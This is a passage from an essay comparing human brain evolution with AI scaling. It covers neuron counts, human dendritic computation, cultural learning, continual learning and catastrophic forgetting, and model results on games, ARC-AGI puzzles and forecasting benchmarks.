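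Neuron counts in whales could also disprove the narrower claim. Researchers who count neurons in thin slices under a microscope have reported 13 billion in the cortex of a minke whale, 15 billion in a harbour porpoise and more than 37 billion in a pilot whale. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* contrasts the pilot whale figure with a prediction of about 3 billion, based on counts of dissolved tissue in related land animals. The two methods usually agree, so a twelvefold gap is surprising. If the higher figure is right, people do not have the most cortical neurons, and Herculano-Houzel's explanation fails unless pilot whales are much cleverer than anyone has shown.

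Bird intelligence is hard to explain by brain size, but easier to explain by neuron count. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams. In 2016, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found that birds pack neurons very densely, so that a macaw has slightly more in its forebrain than a macaque monkey has in its much larger cortex. Ravens still do better than their neuron count would predict. In 2020, Simone Pika and colleagues gave eight ravens a set of tests designed for apes, and on most of them the ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans. An orangutan has nearly seven times as many cortical neurons as a raven has in the corresponding part of its brain. However, the sample was small, and it was unusual because the ravens had been raised by people.

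Birds lack the six-layered cortex of mammals. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports that the complex circuits behind intelligence probably arose separately in birds and mammals. Animals with different wiring can therefore develop similar skills, which gives some reason to hope that a machine need not copy the cortex.

### Whether a human neuron does more

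Comparing brains by neuron count assumes that a human neuron and a rat neuron are equivalent. An artificial unit adds up its weighted inputs, but a real neuron's dendrites can also amplify them. When enough neighbouring synapses are active together, molecules called NMDA receptors amplify the signal on that branch of the dendrite, so the effect of one synapse depends on the activity of others nearby.

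In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) simulated a large cell from a rat's cortex in detail, fed it random input, and trained artificial networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. One hidden unit was enough for a simple textbook neuron, but the detailed cell required seven layers with 128 channels each. The final version, published in 2021, gave a range of five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, ELSC, translates this into 600 to 900 artificial units per neuron. Without NMDA receptors in the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer could copy it.

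Copying a cell's every response is a stricter requirement than doing the same useful work, so multiplying 16 billion cortical neurons by 900 may overstate what is needed to do the brain's work. The institute says it is not yet clear which of these abilities the brain uses.

Idan Segev and Michael London returned to the question with human cells in a study that appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, the university's press release, says that human neurons are capable of far more complex computations than those of other mammals. The experiment was narrower. As Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, explain in the preprint, the team simulated 12 human and 12 rat cells and no other species. They also did not look for the size of network each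 cell needed. They used the same three-layer network for every cell and measured how badly it copied the cell's spikes:

score = ½ log₁₀ [1,000 × (1 − A)]

A is the chance that the network assigns a higher spike probability to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random millisecond without one. The score is 0 when A is 0.999 and 1 when A is 0.9.

The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22. The team's data page, Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, lists scores from 0.31 to 0.43 for the human cells and from 0.19 to 0.25 for the rat cells, so the groups do not overlap. By the formula, these averages mean the network gets about six comparisons in 1,000 wrong for a human cell and about three for a rat cell. Twice the error doesn't mean a human neuron is twice as powerful, because the scores depend on the network the team chose. The ranking of the cells is more reliable, since it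 stayed almost the same when the team tried shallower and deeper networks.

The total surface area of the dendrites was the best single predictor of the score and accounted for 74% of the variation. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave every cell rat synapses, the difference between the species shrank but did not disappear, so both the shape of the cell and the stronger amplification at human synapses contribute to it.

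The result weakens the quantity view less than the press release suggests. The simulation puts one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every micrometre of dendrite, so a larger cell has more inputs to combine. Real cells in the upper layers of human cortex average 11.6 millimetres of dendrite, compared with 5.5 in rodents, according to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*. Part of what makes a human neuron "different" is therefore that it has more synapses, and a measure of quantity that counts synapses instead of neurons already includes this.

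It is also unclear when the difference arose. All primates might have more complex neurons than rats, in which case neuron complexity would not explain how people differ from chimpanzees. *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* reports that the dendrites of human upper-layer cells are about three times as large as those of macaques and rodents, which hints that people differ from other primates too. But according to the same review, human tissue for research always comes from higher-order areas, because surgeons spare the regions for language and the senses. The rat cells came from an area that handles touch, so some of the difference may be between brain regions rather than species. Dolan (2026), in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, reports that the researchers hope to test other primates next.

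### Whether growth changes the design

Werbos and Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, make the broadest case that human brains differ in kind. Their article is a perspective, which argues from other people's findings and reports no new experiment. They sort mammals into four architectures, called rodent, primate, human and cetacean, and claim that no lineage moved up "by adding more of the same".

Werbos and Wack's best evidence comes from other researchers' comparison of ten species. In nine of them, from shrews to macaques, species with larger neurons also have more ion channels (the pores that carry electrical current) in each patch of membrane, so a given volume of cortex has the same total capacity for current. Human neurons have far fewer channels than this pattern predicts. Werbos and Wack suggest that having fewer channels saves energy, and they guess that the brain spends it on long-distance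 connections.

Other parts of their scheme are weaker. They say the rodent architecture lets an animal learn only from its own experience, yet rats learn which foods are safe by smelling them on other rats' breath. They also rely on the disputed figure of 37 billion neurons for the pilot whale, and they admit that nobody has recorded from a whale's brain during complex behaviour.

Larger brains are also wired differently, even without any new design. Across 59 mammal species, the volume of white matter, which carries the brain's long-distance connections, rises as the volume of grey matter to the power 1.23. Doubling the grey matter therefore takes about 2.3 times as much white matter. Primates need less because their connections become sparser as their brains get larger. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* found this pattern across 14 primate species, and also found that larger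 brains have longer communication paths, tighter local clusters and more differences between the left and right halves. A large primate brain is a different network from a small one, even if it grew by the same rules. Part of the argument over whether the human brain is bigger or different therefore has no answer, because the brain could not have grown so much without its network changing too.

### People with less brain

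Among humans, brain size is only weakly related to intelligence. In 2022, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 194 samples totalling more than 26,000 people and found that most reasonable ways of analysing them gave a correlation in the mid-0.20s between brain volume and IQ. A correlation of 0.25 means volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ scores. Someone whose brain is larger than about 84% of other people's would, on average, score about four points above the mean. Volume is a crude measure of how many neurons someone has, and as Astral Codex Ten points out, nobody has checked whether people with higher IQs have more neurons.

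Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of the cortex to stop severe epilepsy in a child. Margaret Pulsifer and colleagues reported on 71 such children in 2004. Of the 53 with suitable tests, 34 had an IQ within 15 points of their score before the operation. Many had low scores both times because the disease had already done harm. Still, some people who have this surgery in childhood go on to hold jobs and speak normally.

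A person with one hemisphere has roughly eight billion cortical neurons, about as many as a gorilla. If the number of cortical neurons gave people language and foresight, halving it should take away most of both. That number also varies about twofold among people with both hemispheres intact in the studies that *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares, although counting errors may account for some of the spread. So doubling the number of cortical neurons can't by itself account for the difference between people and other apes.

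In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern takes such cases as signs that brains have many more connections than they need. That fits his idea that a surplus helps people generalise, as long as half the usual surplus is enough. Half a neocortex has some 82 trillion synapses, still about 29 for every parameter in Kimi K3.

### What culture adds

The third explanation is that people became intelligent largely by learning from one another. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that a modest change in our ability to learn from others let knowledge build up over generations, until no individual could have worked it out alone. One of his examples is Burke and Wills, explorers who became stranded in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that local people lived on, but did not prepare it safely, and grew weaker the more they ate.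 Both men died, while their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha people took him in. The explorers had normal-sized human brains and a strong reason to solve the problem, but they lacked the local knowledge.

In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical problems, such as tracking hidden objects, comparing quantities and using tools, the children and the chimpanzees both got 68% right and the orangutans 59%. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children got 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%.

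A child of that age has a brain more than twice as large as an adult chimpanzee's, so if size brought general intelligence, the children should have led on the physical problems too. The social results are harder to interpret, because a human always gave the tests and children have practised reading human gestures all their lives. Children also pull far ahead on physical problems a few years later, which could be due to what they learn from other people or to slow brain growth.

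In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues tested whether groups of nursery-school children and chimpanzees could build on what their members discovered. They gave the groups a puzzle box with three stages, each harder than the last and with a better reward. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached the final stage. The children who did best had received the most help and copied the most. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the final stage in 30 hours.

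Culture also explains changes that biology can't. Modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, but writing is little more than 5,000 years old. Werbos and Wack note that average IQ rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century while the brain stayed biologically the same. Psychologists disagree about what that rise means, but it is about eight times the score difference associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in brain volume.

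Culture explains only part of human intelligence. Chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn to talk or do algebra, so something in our biology must make that learning possible. That biology may itself have depended on culture. In 2012, Herculano-Houzel and Karina Fonseca-Azevedo calculated that an ape on raw food could not eat enough in a day to support both a large body and a brain like ours, and suggested that cooking removed the limit. If so, learning to cook allowed larger brains, which could then hold more knowledge.

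### What this implies for machines

A person has about twice as many cortical neurons as a gorilla, but doubling the size of a language model makes much less difference than the gap in intelligence between the two species. By the Chinchilla law, doubling a model's size reduces the training text needed to reach the same performance by less than half. Either brains gain far more from growth than models do, or human intelligence also depended on other changes. Culture makes the second explanation more plausible, because a small improvement in learning from others can have a very large effect once knowledge starts to accumulate.

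Language models can get much of what culture provides without evolving anything, because they train on the written record. Werbos and Wack similarly say that a model's abilities depend more on its training text than on its architecture alone. If Henrich is right, this supports high expectations for scale and data, at least for knowledge people have written down. But Byrnes's doubt about imitation still applies, since reading the record may not teach a model to add to it.

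The growth of the human brain is a fair precedent for enlarging a design that already works, as OpenAI did between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But when primate brains grew, their design had already let animals learn quickly from little experience for millions of years. Our ancestors inherited their basic architecture, their drives and probably most of their learning rule from animals with smaller brains. A Transformer trained by backpropagation to predict text starts with none of these, so we can't infer from primate brains whether enlarging it leads to human-like judgement.

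## Whether a system must keep learning after training

Primates keep learning for as long as they live. An employee's synapses change with each day's work, so after six months she knows which client hates phone calls and which shortcuts cause trouble later. A deployed language model doesn't learn this way, because its weights stay the same even after a billion conversations. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out, telling a chatbot that it did a good job has no effect on its weights.

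If a model's weights are fixed after training, anything new has to reach it through its current input. For each token, a Transformer calculates how relevant every earlier token is and combines information from the relevant ones. If the input lists five invented words with their translations, the model can translate one of them later in the same input. This is in-context learning, the ability that surprised people in GPT-3. When the conversation ends, the results of these calculations no longer affect the model. To carry something over, the software has to save it, for example as written notes, and add it to a later input.

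### Why developers keep the weights fixed

The obvious alternative is to go on running backpropagation while people use the model. But the same weights serve many tasks, so learning a new task can ruin old ones. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s. A toy network with two weights, w and v, is enough to show it:

output = w × a + v × b

In task A, the inputs are a = 1 and b = 0, and the right answer is 2. In task B, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 6. Both weights start at zero, and only the weight w is used in both tasks.

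1. The network trains on task A. Since b is 0, v has a slope of zero and stays where it is, while w rises to 2. Task A is now right.
2. The network trains on task B alone. The output is 2 and should be 6. Both inputs are 1, so the two slopes are equal and each weight rises by 2. Now w is 4, v is 2, and task B is right.
3. The network returns to task A and gives 4 instead of 2.

The network could solve both tasks with w = 2 and v = 4. Training on B alone missed that solution because B's error did not depend on A. Alternating between the tasks does find it. After another round of training on A, the answer to B is off by 2, and each further round halves the error.

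Teaching a language model new facts can make it forget much of what it already knew. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a small model new facts and then retested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% when training could change every weight, and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added weights. A third method changed only the few memory slots that the model used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. With this method, the model learned the new facts equally well, and its score fell by only 11%.

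Developers can also mix old training text with the new. In 2024, Adam Ibrahim and colleagues found that 5% old text was enough when the new text was similar, and 25% when the old text was English and the new text was German. The updated models did about as well as models retrained from scratch on all the text. So a company that keeps its training data can update a model from time to time without it losing much of what it had learned.

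Updating a model during every conversation is riskier. Transformer notes that if user feedback changed the weights immediately, malicious users could easily make the model racist. Testing for dangerous abilities before release would also be harder, because the model could acquire them afterwards.

### The brain's fast and slow stores

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting by having two memory stores. The hippocampus records an experience quickly, then replays it to the cortex, which learns slowly and mixes the new material with the old. They illustrated this with a network that had learned facts about plants and animals. Teaching it only about penguins, which swim but can't fly, damaged what it knew about other animals. When they mixed penguins in with the other examples, the network learned about them more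 slowly but with little damage.

The theory fits the case of Henry Molaison, who lost much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain in a 1953 operation for epilepsy. Afterward, he could not remember new people or events for more than a few minutes, but he kept many memories from long before the operation.

There is also direct evidence of replay. In 1994, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that hippocampal cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. In 2009, Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted the bursts of activity in which most of this replay occurs, and the rats learned a maze more slowly. In 2007, Björn Rasch and colleagues had people smell roses while learning the locations of pairs of cards. When people smelled roses again during deep sleep, they remembered 97% of the locations they had learned, compared with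 86% without the smell.

These experiments are good evidence that replay in sleep strengthens memories. They are weaker evidence that it protects older knowledge, which they did not test. The cortex can also sometimes learn quickly. In 2007, Dorothy Tse and colleagues found that rats that already knew where several flavours of food were hidden could learn a new location in one trial, and within two days they no longer needed the hippocampus to remember it. McClelland later revised the theory to allow for fast learning of things that fit existing knowledge.

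### Forgetting in people and in Transformers

People also experience some interference. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues had people and networks learn one task, then a second, and tested them again on the first. When the tasks were similar, both learned the second more easily but then did worse on the first. Some people avoided the interference, but those who did not were better at learning what the tasks had in common.

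*Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2026) compares people with Transformers more closely. Participants saw a ring of seven pictures and seven numbers, with a picture in the middle that matched one in the ring. The right answer was always the number three places clockwise from the match. A learner could work out this rule, which also works for new pictures, or memorise the number that went with each picture. Later tests showed which they had done.

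| Training | People, rule | Transformers, rule | People, memory | Transformers, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures equally common | 86% | nearly 100% | 7% | about 10% |
| One picture on over 90% of trials | 17% | about 10% | 97% | nearly 100% |

Guessing would get 10% right. Both people and networks learned the rule from varied pictures and the answers from repeated ones. When training mixed the two, 34% of people and 62% of the networks learned both the rule and the answers.

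Training order mattered only for people. Those who saw varied pictures first were better at the rule than those who began with repetition, and they remembered the repeated pictures just as well. The networks lost whichever they learned first, the rule or the memorised answers, as they learned the other. The difference is real, but the comparison wasn't equal. The networks trained on about 640,000 examples, while each person had 120 trials, so they had far more opportunity to overwrite what they had learned first. The networks were also tiny and had no earlier training.

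In-context learning can fade with further training. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) reports that enough repetition can shift a model from using its input towards relying on its weights, and *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) works out conditions under which this happens. A model that kept training on the same routine work every day might therefore get worse at using new information in its input, which models now rely on to handle new situations.

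### Is continual learning the missing piece?

Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their own failures. He compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes, which would teach no one to play. When Patel writes an essay with a model, its suggestions become good after about four paragraphs of corrections, but it loses what it learned about his taste when the session ends. He says summaries of past work don't solve the problem because they leave things out. For example, the programming tool Claude Code would often undo an improvement because the summary omitted the reason for it.

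Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in October 2025, when he told Patel that models lack anything like sleep, in which the brain seems to distil the day's experience into its connections. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Rich Sutton also argue that AI systems should learn from a continuous stream of experience lasting years, with rewards based on measured results instead of human ratings. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more. It shows that a program can go far beyond human examples, at least where a computer can check the results.

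Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied in a February 2026 interview with Patel that fixed parameters may be enough. He said that models might not need to learn on the job in this way, because they have broad knowledge from training and an input of a million tokens can hold days' worth of human learning. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a million tokens is about three weeks of everything a person hears and reads. If sights and sounds count too, a million tokens would hold only 11 hours, even at Patel's lowest estimate of sensory data.

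A standard Transformer compares every token with every earlier one, so an input 500 times as long needs 250,000 times as many comparisons. TBPN Digest's *why continual learning—not raw intelligence—is the real bottleneck to AGI* (2025) reports Patel's view that going from two million tokens to a billion, a 500-fold increase, is not economically feasible without a new design.

Notes take fewer resources, and unlike a human memory, they can be used by any number of copies of a model. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, his reply to the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz says that once he has worked out how to make AI do something, the job is done. OpenAI is also trying to make notes more reliable. According to its *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can search its earlier messages and test results for details missing from its notes.

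A third option is frequent retraining. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, described developers retraining a model every week and later every day, partly on data from its work (comments at Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He gave even odds that models would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, while Patel's date was 2032. Something like this already exists for one narrow task. In September 2025, the maker of the programming tool Cursor said that it retrained its code-completion model several times a day, using data on whether users accepted its suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. This method requires hundreds of millions of requests a day, so it is a poor analogy for how an employee learns from one manager.

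In the same comments, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that the gap is one of degree. He thinks people at work mostly notice when something went well or badly and adjust, which reinforcement learning can also do. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. This seems right, but learning less from each attempt is the same problem as the gap in sample efficiency. If that gap remains large, a model may never get enough feedback from one workplace to learn this way.

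Researchers at AI labs have been more optimistic than Patel about how soon continual learning will be solved. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in December 2025 that he expected a first version within a year, but that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

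### Practice at an unfamiliar game

Epoch AI's EBR-bench measures how much models improve with practice. A model plays the opening part of *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card game in which the player can complete up to 21 objectives. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The model gets ten attempts, and its score is the better of the last two. Its weights stay fixed, and when its input reaches a set length, usually 250,000 tokens, software replaces that input with a summary. The model can therefore learn only through these summaries and its own notes.

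In the first results, in July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found that three leading models did not improve over 30 playthroughs and scored far below an experienced player's 20 objectives. In this game, damage uses up the player's cards, and the day ends when the cards run out. The experienced player took 0.6 points of damage a round, so a day lasted about 15 rounds, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 and lasted fewer than eight. The models also tried few of the possible decks, though the best deck can score twice as much as the worst.

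Outside auditors found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with anecdotes instead of strategy. But poor notes were only part of the problem, because an expert's advice added just 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later, more specific guide helped more.

To separate learning from initial skill, Epoch AI compares a run of ten playthroughs with a run of only two. At the time of the July audit, the gains from the extra practice were zero or negative. By October, according to *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Until September, however, runs of 18 playthroughs brought little more than runs of ten, while people can need dozens of playthroughs to master the game.

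Epoch AI also recruited 15 people, two of whom dropped out. The best player completed all 21 objectives. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have scored higher on average than the median person and occasionally matched the best. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing that researcher's reports, Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one very strong card. The best human player had also used the card, which Epoch AI has since banned because it lets players avoid much of the strategy. The scores don't show whether people or models learn faster. Epoch AI measures people's gains relative to their first two games, which they knew wouldn't count, so those gains may look too large compared with the models'.

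Other tests also show improvement with fixed weights. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* compared successive models on 18 tasks where they started at similar levels and found that the gain from two hours of practice doubled about every three months. That trend covers only eight months of releases, and ByteDance develops models itself. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, Astra completed levels in fewer actions than the human baseline, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the input. Some of the apparent inability to learn therefore depends on how well the software preserves what the model has seen.

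Parth Asawa and colleagues built CL-BENCH, a benchmark with tasks such as forecasting disease outbreaks and querying databases. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* reports that keeping earlier work in the input worked better on this benchmark than dedicated memory products. Asawa's definition of continual learning, as AI Engineer (2026) reports it, is more demanding than any of these tests. It requires a system to learn from little experience, while it is in use, and to remain stable over long periods.

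### Methods that change the weights during use

Several groups are trying to let a model's weights change safely during use. The simplest approach is test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on the problem it is about to solve. In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues applied this to Chollet's ARC puzzles. They rotated and recoloured the few worked examples in each puzzle to make more, then used these to train a small add-on to the model before it answered. A model with eight billion parameters solved 53% of the puzzles, and on some versions of the test the method raised accuracy sixfold. But each add-on was used for only one puzzle, so the model could not apply what it had learned to the next.

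AlphaProof did something similar at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, by training on variations of them until it could prove the originals. This took up to three days, whereas contestants had nine hours.

Test-time training can also replace part of a long input. In December 2025, Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues described a model that trains some of its layers on a text while reading it, storing a compressed version in its weights. With three billion parameters and 128,000 tokens of input, it predicted text about as well as a standard Transformer and ran 2.7 times faster. It was much worse at finding a particular detail in the text, which is also a weakness of human memory.

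Google's nested learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues introduced in 2025, comes closer to the theory of fast and slow stores. Some parts of the network update after every short stretch of text, and others update much less often. Their test model, Hope, had up to 1.3 billion parameters and averaged about 57% on language and common-sense tests, compared with 52% for a Transformer of the same size. It scored less than one point higher than Titans, an earlier Google design. The tests mostly measure ordinary language skills, so they don't show that Hope could learn a job over several months.

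Lasting changes to a model's weights still cause forgetting. In 2025, researchers at MIT introduced SEAL, which trains a model to write its own training text from a passage and then updates its weights on that text. The model then correctly answered 47% of questions about the passage without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% when it had trained on the passage alone. But as it trained on one passage after another, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones.

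### How much fixed parameters matter

Molaison's case suggests that judgement doesn't always depend on forming new lasting memories. After his operation he had an IQ of 112 and could hold a conversation and solve puzzles. A model with fixed weights has some advantages over him, since it can keep weeks of text in its context and consult its notes. If it judges a single case badly when its input contains all the relevant facts, the cause is more likely to be what it learned in training than its inability to learn afterwards.

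But Molaison could not have learned a new profession from notes. Fixed parameters are a more serious limitation when good judgement depends on long experience of one workplace, especially if that experience is hard to put into words. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own real work in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee. The models may have failed for reasons unrelated to learning.

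People and models learn through different kinds of mechanisms, but the gap in what they can do looks more like a matter of degree. Engineers have narrowed that gap quickly in 2026 without changing model weights during use, at least for tasks that last hours or days and whose lessons fit into notes. There is not yet good evidence that notes and longer inputs will be enough for skills that take months to build. Methods that change weights during use have so far worked only on small models, single problems or tasks with plentiful feedback.

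## Whether larger models judge more like people

Whether larger models judge more like people is a separate question from whether they judge better. A model can judge as well as a person without judging in the same way. A chess program can beat every grandmaster by examining millions of positions a second, which no grandmaster does. A model could also give poor advice because it closely imitates human judgement, including its mistakes.

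### What expert judgement is

Herbert Simon, who helped estimate how many chunks a chess master knows, thought expert intuition worked the same way in every field. A cue in the situation brings back a memory, and the memory supplies the answer. In 1992 he wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

The psychologist Gary Klein reached a similar view in the 1980s by interviewing fire commanders. He expected them to compare options, but mostly they hadn't. They recognised what kind of fire it was, thought of an action that usually works on such fires, and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they changed the plan or thought of another. So Klein's experts rely on a quick mental simulation as well as recognition.

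Daniel Kahneman had more reason to distrust intuition. As a young officer in the Israeli army, he helped predict which recruits would do well in officer training. The predictions were little better than guesses, but he and his colleagues stayed confident in each new one. In 2009 he and Klein wrote a joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, to find out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition is reliable when the same cues tend to precede the same outcomes and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses who care for premature babies can sometimes sense an infection before a blood test shows it. People who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead gain confidence with experience, but little skill.

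Chess meets both conditions, and neural networks can play it well by recognition alone. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Transformers on ten million games in which a strong chess program had scored the possible moves. The networks then chose moves without searching ahead. The largest, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. Smaller versions were weaker. So a larger stock of patterns does improve judgment when the environment is regular and feedback is plentiful.

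Human judgment is a low standard for a model to match when events don't follow regular patterns. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 comparisons of experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

Recognition helps least in unfamiliar cases, though an expert may still notice that a case is unfamiliar. Klein tells of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying a kitchen fire that would not die down. The room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. The lieutenant could tell that the fire didn't fit any pattern he knew, and he ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong. The floor collapsed soon afterwards, because the fire was in the basement.

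### Puzzles and games that are new each time

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests use only unfamiliar cases. In ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Some puzzles combine several rules, and in others a shape serves as a symbol, such as a key that shows which colour to use. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. The people it tested scored about 60% on average.

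The best models scored 3% in May 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 95% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90%, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 95.8% and cost 50 cents a puzzle.

Size alone probably explains little of this rise. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and called its largest model so far, scored about 10% on the original ARC-AGI test and less than 1% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-4o scored under 5% on the original test. A few weeks after GPT-4.5's release, the reasoning model o3 scored 53% on the original test at a moderate setting, although it was probably not the largest of these models.

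Very small networks can also do surprisingly well with the right training. In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau reported 8% on ARC-AGI-2 for a network with only seven million parameters, when many models thousands of times larger scored less. The winners of that year's ARC Prize contest scored 24% with a model of four billion parameters, which they trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles and then again on each test puzzle. But these systems were trained for this one kind of puzzle, and Chollet himself argues that such training can raise a score without raising intelligence.

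That objection may apply to leading models as well. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to the puzzles' standard colours, although the input contained only numbers. Its training had evidently included a good deal of ARC material, so the format was familiar even though the exact test puzzles were new.

The harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions, also affects a model's score. In late 2025 the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% without changing the model's weights. Poetiq's software had the model propose a solution, check it against the examples and revise it. This raised the cost per puzzle from under a dollar to about $31.

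ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games in which the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a person who is new to the game:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

A model that needs ten times as many actions as the human baseline scores 1% for that level. This harsh formula partly explains why the best score in March was only 0.5%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to an ARC Prize finding that OpenAI quotes.

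In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives ARC Prize's results for two later models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. These results appear below with the two scores for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Standard harness | Cost | OpenAI's input management | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | – | 99.9% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | $5,500 | 98.2% | $1,500 |
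| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | $24,200 | 100% | $4,100 |

With the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Sol by about 15 points. Changing the harness adds 43 points to Sol's score and 30 to Astra's, so the harness matters more than the choice between the two models. However, OpenAI may have trained both models to work well with its own input management.

The harness cannot explain the rise from 0.5% to 62.7%, since both are standard results. The models improved a great deal, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell why. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without separating their effects. Developers could also practise on the games ARC Prize had made public.

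A longer game gives people more of an advantage. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests on Slay the Spire, a card game in which early choices limit later ones. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to win to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of runs and GPT-6 Astra won 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

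The game is nearly ten years old, so the models had probably been trained on a lot of writing about it. Epoch AI therefore tried the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's. Top players win about 95%. Astra's skill clearly doesn't depend only on advice in its training data, but people who have mastered these games still choose much better.

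### Forecasts

Forecasting is closer to everyday judgement because nobody can look up the answer. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks models and people about future events. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, scored 0.081 after adjustment for question difficulty, and the best model scored 0.101 (lower is better). These scores are roughly equivalent to always giving the eventual outcome a probability of 72% and 68%, respectively. Based on the trend, the institute expected models to match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028.

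The leading model was GPT-4.5, a large model that scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-2. In ForecastBench's first results, models trained with more computation also tended to forecast better. Large-scale pretraining therefore seems to help more with forecasts, which draw on wide knowledge of how things usually turn out, than with new puzzles. The evidence is imperfect because some entries received the prediction market's forecast and could stay close to it.

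### Work that an employer would accept

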